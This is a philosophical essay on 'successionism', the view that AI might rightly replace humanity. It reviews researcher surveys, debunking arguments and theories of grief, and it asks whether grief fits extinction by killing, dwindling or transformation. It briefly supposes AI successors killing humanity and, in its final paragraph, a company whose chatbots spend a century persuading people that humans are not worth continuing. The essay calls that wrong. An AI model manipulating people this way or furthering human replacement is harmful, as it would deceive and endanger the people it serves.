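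Surveys of AI researchers have a similar gap. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of thousands of researchers asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in four different ways, according to its *FAQ*. The median answer was a 5% chance on three versions and 10% on the other. One version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which groups a world without people together with one where people survive but have lost control. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers objected to how the questions were framed and to the survey's links with funders concerned about AI risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* examined thousands of researchers' own descriptions of their worries and found that most were about more immediate social problems.

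Public arguments between experts also reveal little about whether they would accept successors. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that guests who disagreed about extinction from AI differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether we could recover from mistakes. Guests often left their values unstated, perhaps because they assumed everyone shared them.

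The only figures on how many AI professionals would accept replacement are informal estimates by one Berkeley researcher, Andrew Critch, reported in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He thinks about 10% accept human extinction because AI will be "morally superior to humans", and about another 5% because AI will be fitter to survive and most species die out anyway. The article, which warns against utilitarians at AI companies, counts the 10% as following utilitarian logic, but someone could think machines would be morally superior for non-utilitarian reasons, such as keeping their promises. An anonymous survey would be better evidence, since people may hide such views at work. The article mentions an xAI employee who lost his job after posting his.

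### Can a cause discredit a belief?

In a 2025 essay, Jan Kulveit offers an explanation of why some people would welcome AI replacing humanity. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and nearly everyone wants to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will surpass them, afraid of catastrophe, and anxious not to end up on the wrong side of history. The last few centuries have also taught them that technology usually makes life better. These thoughts conflict, and ideas that relieve the conflict tend to spread. For example, worried engineers can see themselves as heroes for building AI if they believe that humans are petty and cruel, that machines deserve to inherit the future, and that nobody can stop them anyway.

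Kulveit does not say that everyone resolves the conflict this way. Engineers can also tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to get there first. He thinks the pressure is greatest on people close to advanced AI, so successionism should be more common among them. Critch's estimates could fit this prediction, or they could reflect that people who already look forward to artificial successors are more likely to take jobs in AI. A better test would follow engineers over several years to see whether those who became most distressed were the most likely to become successionists. Some of them may never have felt distress, because they had always assumed that progress was good.

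Successionists can explain their opponents' views in a similar way. They can argue that natural selection favoured people who cared for their relatives and allies, so we feel attached to our own kind whether or not it deserves it. This explains love of family better than love of humanity, because natural selection does not favour traits for the sake of the species. Our ancestors had no reason to care about strangers on other continents, and sometimes had reason to fight their neighbours. An evolutionary explanation of our concern for eight billion people therefore has to include how that concern spread so far, and part of the answer may be that people came to see that strangers matter too.

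Kulveit's story and the evolutionary one are both useful for debunking arguments, which try to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. The philosopher Guy Kahane pointed out in 2011 that such an argument must also show that the cause is "off-track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth. Suppose a woman tosses a coin, and because it lands heads she believes that her husband is in Leeds. The coin would have landed the same way wherever he was, so once she realises this she should give up the belief. But if she believes it because she saw him board the train there, the cause of her belief is a good reason for it. And if the belief came from the coin but he has just telephoned her from Leeds station, she now has a good reason to keep it.

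Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he separates that judgement from his explanation of why it spreads. To turn the explanation into an objection, he would have to show that successionists would hold their view however weak the arguments for it were. He suggests that questions about value and the distant future are so hard that people can find impressive reasons for almost any conclusion they want. That is a good reason for both sides to distrust their own arguments. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone may also find that belief comforting, because she can no longer blame herself for failing to prevent it.

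The evolutionary argument is stronger against some claims than others. If I believe that humans are the most valuable beings in the universe from every point of view, it should worry me that evolution would have made me believe this whether or not it was true. But if I only say that I love humanity, there may be no further fact I could be wrong about, just as a mother can learn why evolution made her love her son without having any reason to love him less.

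Successionists who appeal to evolution may undermine their own view, because evolution also explains why we seek pleasure and think pain is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits our attachment to humanity, it may also discredit the idea that a galaxy of happy machines would be good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have replied that impartial concern for everyone's welfare is less open to this objection, because evolution would not have favoured it, and that we know pain is bad from feeling it. Someone who loves humanity might similarly say that she knows what is good about it from living among people.

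Debunking arguments are therefore most useful against people whose only support for their view is a strong feeling. An engineer who finds Shiller's argument a relief should check it more carefully for that reason, but she can't tell from her relief which premise is false.

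## Whether grief would be the right response

The cause of an emotion does not settle whether the emotion is fitting. A man who cries at his best friend's funeral partly because he is drunk still has reason to grieve. Whether grief would be a fitting response to the end of humanity depends on what sort of loss grief responds to, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What grief is about

In *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that we grieve for people in whom we have invested our practical identities, a term he takes from Christine Korsgaard. A practical identity is a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a Muslim, a psychiatrist or Ella's friend. Most such descriptions involve other people. If Ella dies, her friend loses some of her reasons for acting and has to work out who she can be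 without Ella.

Cholbi concludes that we grieve for the relationship as it was before the death. He argues that grief cannot just be about what the dead person lost, because people grieve for someone who chose euthanasia to avoid a painful end, and believers grieve for relatives they think are in heaven. Nor can it just be about what the survivors lost, because people also grieve for neglectful parents and abusive spouses. He also rejects Seneca's advice to replace a lost friend at once, as one would a lost cloak, because a new friend, however good, still leaves something missing.

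Grief can therefore be fitting even when a death was bad for nobody, which helps here because a species has no welfare to lose. But Cholbi's account also limits who can grieve, since he thinks the deaths of strangers call for sympathy or indignation instead. Someone who loves humanity in the way Scheffler describes might grieve for it, while someone who has never given it much thought might feel only horror at the killing. Mourning is less restricted. According to *Grief*, a Shepherd Express review of Cholbi's book, mourning is a public act, so people can mourn a genocide without having known any of the victims. They could mourn humanity in the same way, even if few of them grieved.

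A rival account fits extinction better. Ratcliffe and Richardson argue in *Grief over Non-Death Losses* that grief over a death has the same structure as grief over illness, unemployment or the end of a relationship, because each involves experiencing the loss of certain possibilities. A couple who learn that they cannot have children may grieve although nobody has died. On this account, people could also grieve for great-grandchildren they had been counting on but never had a relationship with. *Grief and the non-death losses of Covid-19* cites studies that found overlaps between bereavement and people's reactions to divorce, job loss and forced rehousing. It also warns that surveys asking about "grief or loss" cannot show which of the two people felt.

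On the rival account, not every lost possibility can warrant grief, since a man who marries one woman loses the possibility of marrying all the others. Presumably only possibilities that had shaped his life count. If so, whether grief is fitting depends on the griever's own life under both accounts, and two people could respond differently to the end of humanity without either being mistaken.

### Endings that are not bad overall

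People often grieve over changes they would not want to undo. Three ordinary examples resemble the end of a species in different ways.

When a father dies at ninety-five, other people may expect his children to come to terms with it sooner because the death seems timely, as *The Loss of Parents in Later Life* suggests. Nobody would deny them the chance to mourn. The end of a species could also be expected and peaceful, but if Lenman is right that a species has no old age, it is hard to say when its end would be timely. The father's children can also talk to one another afterwards, whereas no humans would be left to do so after the end of humanity.

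A father may cry when his daughter leaves home, even though nobody has died and she may be happier than ever, because he will no longer hear her practising the trumpet before breakfast. In the transformation case, too, the people one loves go on but a way of living with them ends. However, the daughter can come home for Christmas, whereas people who had copied themselves into computers might be unable to return.

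When a community's language dies out, the last speakers can grieve for jokes and prayers that do not translate, even if their grandchildren are better off for having grown up with a more widely spoken language. This is the closest example to the dwindling case, since nobody dies early and others flourish nearby. One difference is that the young people who no longer speak the language are still the old people's grandchildren. Another is that recordings might let someone learn the language again, whereas bringing humans back would require frozen embryos and somebody willing to raise them.

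### A lament with no victim

Travis Timmerman argues in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that people could reasonably lament the end of humanity even if it made nobody's life worse. He uses "lament" for any serious negative attitude, such as sadness or dread.

Timmerman imagines overwhelming evidence that intelligent life will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. In 2030, we learn that a black hole will destroy the planet just before life begins. Nobody alive is worse off, and the inhabitants would have shared none of our history, but it would be callous not to care. Timmerman infers that how much we should lament an outcome depends partly on how much worse the world is, from an impartial point of view, than we had good reason to expect. Artificial successors could remove this reason for lament if they flourished as much as humans would have, because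 the world would then be no worse than we had expected.

His other principle concerns people's own losses. The Griswold family spend years planning a trip to the Louvre and take art history classes to prepare, but the museum burns down the night before their visit. They go on bicycle tours and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than the one they planned. Timmerman thinks they were still right to lament the fire. The more central the lost good was to a person's identity at the time, the more appropriate such a lament is. A woman who had chosen her job, her home and her husband with children in mind could reasonably lament universal infertility even if the rest of her life went just as well. Flourishing successors would not remove her reason to lament, because she wanted children of her own.

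Both principles depend on what people expect, which has an odd result in the dwindling case. People who first learn that humanity will fade away lose a future they had counted on. People born two centuries later have always known this, so they lose much less, although they are closer to the end. Timmerman says only that expectations are part of what makes lament appropriate. There must be other grounds too, since someone born into slavery can reasonably lament it even if she never expected anything else.

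Timmerman also argues that the last generations could live lives as valuable as the ones they had expected. Suppose a young cancer researcher expected her life to be worth 100, and universal infertility takes away 20 by making her research less useful. If she finds new projects worth 20, she has lost nothing overall. He gives several reasons to think she could find them:

- Most jobs mainly benefit people who already exist.
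- The crisis would create new work, for example for therapists.
- People could stop making sacrifices for posterity, and could fly wherever they liked or water as many golf courses as they wanted.
- More than a billion people live in extreme poverty, and someone who took a well-paid job and gave generously to the most effective charities could save hundreds of lives.

The final reason is the most important, but it weakens as the population falls, because the last thousand people would have few others to help. Timmerman accepts this and limits his claim to a world with as many people as today, where most have many years left to live and society has not collapsed into violence. The point about golf courses also fails if anyone comes afterwards, because people who expected conscious successors would still owe them a decent planet.

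### Grief without despair

R. Jay Wallace's lecture *Value, Trauma, and the Future of Humanity* (2014) offers an explanation of why people facing extinction might feel that they could not live valuable lives, even if they still could. He accepts, for the sake of argument, Scheffler's prediction that people would lose confidence in what they do. But he thinks extinction would deprive an activity of value only if it put what makes the activity good out of reach, which it would not do for many of the activities that matter most to us. Wallace therefore interprets the reaction as a trauma, in which a distressing discovery leaves people unable to find value in things that are still good. Similarly, a widow may be unable to enjoy music for a year after her husband's death, even though the music is as good as it was before.

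*On value dependence and meliorative projects* (2021) raises a related doubt about Scheffler's view. If a dying woman can still find much of value in the time she has left, why couldn't a dying humanity? Scheffler could answer that other people will survive her. That may explain why her unfinished research still matters, but it is a less convincing explanation of why supper with her friends matters.

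On Wallace's view, the last people could be right to be sad that humanity was ending but wrong to conclude that nothing was worth doing. He leaves open why the news would be traumatic. In later work, he argues that the humanity people love is more than a biological species, because it has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings. Someone attached to humanity in this sense might well be as shaken by its end as by the death of a loved one.

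### Who would grieve, and when

In *Two problems of fitting grief*, Schönherr classes grief, like anger and resentment, as a backward-looking emotion. This makes it hard to see how anyone could grieve for an extinction that has not happened yet. People do grieve in advance, and *The Loss of Parents in Later Life* found that an adult child's grief begins before the parent dies. But when that grief begins, a father may have forgotten his son's name, so part of the loss has already happened. Nothing comparable has happened to humanity if its end is centuries away.

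Mark Johnston points out in *Boston Review* that young Alvy Singer's despair in *Annie Hall* would seem reasonable if the universe were going to end in six months. The two accounts of grief may explain why. An end that soon would prevent nearly everything the boy had planned, whereas almost none of his plans would be affected if the end came in the year 2700. The distant end should matter more to someone whose life is organised around the very long term, such as a monk who hopes his order will last another thousand years.

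Grieving too early can also mean giving up too soon. A woman whose husband is still in surgery has reason to fear and to hope, but not to grieve as though he were dead. As long as people can still influence whether humanity ends, fear and hope seem more fitting than grief.

The last generations would have more to grieve over, because they would see the schools close and because the projects of Handfield's last generation stop with its members. In the dwindling case, though, they would have had centuries to take up projects that could end with them or that their artificial friends could continue.

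Only the successors could look back on humanity after it had gone. Cholbi points out that bereaved people often continue their relationship with the dead on new terms. They commemorate the dead, look after their legacy and imagine conversations with them, although the dead can no longer forgive or make promises. Successors who had grown up among people could do the same. But *Animal ethical mourning* notes that people differ in what they feel to be a loss, and successors who had never met a human might care no more about us than most people do about the Denisovans.

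Some people would find it consoling to be remembered. Lenman holds that wanting successors who will think about us and our work can be a central and virtuous part of an ethical life, though people can take it too far. An artificial historian who understood a poet's letters could give her much of what she wanted. But being remembered would not console someone who wanted there to be more children. It also would not make up for being killed, just as a murderer who remembers his victim does not make the death less of a loss.

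### Making way for children

Moravec and Sutton compare artificial minds to our children. Whether that comparison should reconcile us to being succeeded depends on why parents can accept making way for their children. The table lists those reasons.

| Why parents can accept making way | Does it hold for artificial successors? |
|---|---|
| The parents will die anyway | Yes for each person, but humanity need not end when they do |
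| The children do not force them out | Yes in the dwindling case, but not in the killing case |
| The parents usually chose to have them | Only for the few people who decide to build or raise them |
| The parents brought them up and know them well | Only if they grow up among people |
| The children can almost certainly enjoy their lives | Nobody can yet tell |
| The children need the house, the job or the land | Perhaps not, if they can live where people cannot |
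| Human life goes on afterwards | No |

The first and last rows of the table matter most. A mother cannot live forever by refusing to make way for her children, but humanity could go on for a very long time beside its successors, so it would be giving up something it could have kept. Part of what reconciles a mother to dying is that there will still be weddings and babies. In making way for her children, she is not agreeing that there should be no more parents and children, which is what the end of humanity would mean.

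Whether the successors meet the conditions in several of the other rows depends on how people make them. A mind that spent twenty years in a family might meet them nearly as well as a child does, while a system that a company trained and released might meet hardly any.

A better comparison may be with a couple who cannot conceive and adopt a daughter. They may love her completely and still have grieved over their infertility, and neither feeling is a mistake. Someone could similarly be proud of our artificial successors and sorry that there will be no more humans. Thinking that the pride ought to cancel the sorrow would repeat Seneca's mistake about friends.

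### Killing, dwindling and transformation

If humanity were killed off, the most fitting responses would be horror and anger. Grief would be fitting too, since nearly every victim would be somebody's friend or relative, but nobody would be left to feel it except perhaps the killers. A splendid successor civilization might remove the impartial reason to lament the lost future, but it would do nothing for the people who died. The comparison with children fails here, because parents would have no reason to be proud of a son who killed them to get their house.

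If humanity dwindles, the fitting response is more like grief over a dying language. Such grief fits people who love human life or have organised their lives around its future. People who are less attached to it may feel only mild regret, and that need not mean they have overlooked anything. Anger would be out of place because nobody has wronged anyone.

For the transformation case, Timmerman discusses an example of McMahan's. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years, most of them probably happy, but it would erase her memories and radically change her character and values. Even if she ought to accept the treatment, she has reason to be sad about losing the life she had planned. People about to transform themselves might have the same reason. If the change took many generations, each person would lose only a little,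 and perhaps nobody would have much to grieve over.

Wallace warns that nearly all meaningful human activities depend in some way on the limits of our biology, and that if we alter those limits too drastically, the activities may seem to lose their value. For example, nobody would train for a marathon if nobody ever got tired. Our descendants might have other pursuits and not miss marathons, but that would not make our sadness a mistake, just as McMahan's patient being content at eighty would not show that she was wrong to cry at twenty.

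### Grief and policy

An ending may deserve grief even if nobody should prevent it. Old people may grieve for their language, but they have no right to stop their grandchildren from speaking another. To be sure of preventing the dwindling case, a government might have to force people to have children, and other people's grief would not justify that. The last generations in the conflict that Handfield predicts might also grieve over an ending that was for the best.

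Grief can still be a reason to do less drastic things, such as recording a language while people still speak it or helping people who want children but cannot afford them. If people are having fewer children only because housing is expensive, a government could try to make it cheaper without forcing anyone to have children.

Conversely, an ending that nobody grieves over may still be wrong to cause. Killing a hermit whom nobody would miss is still murder. Indifference to humanity as a whole would not excuse ending it, either. Suppose a company spent a century using its chatbots to convince people that humans were not worth continuing. By the end, hardly anyone would grieve over extinction or lose a future they had expected. The company would still have wronged them, partly by making them indifferent.
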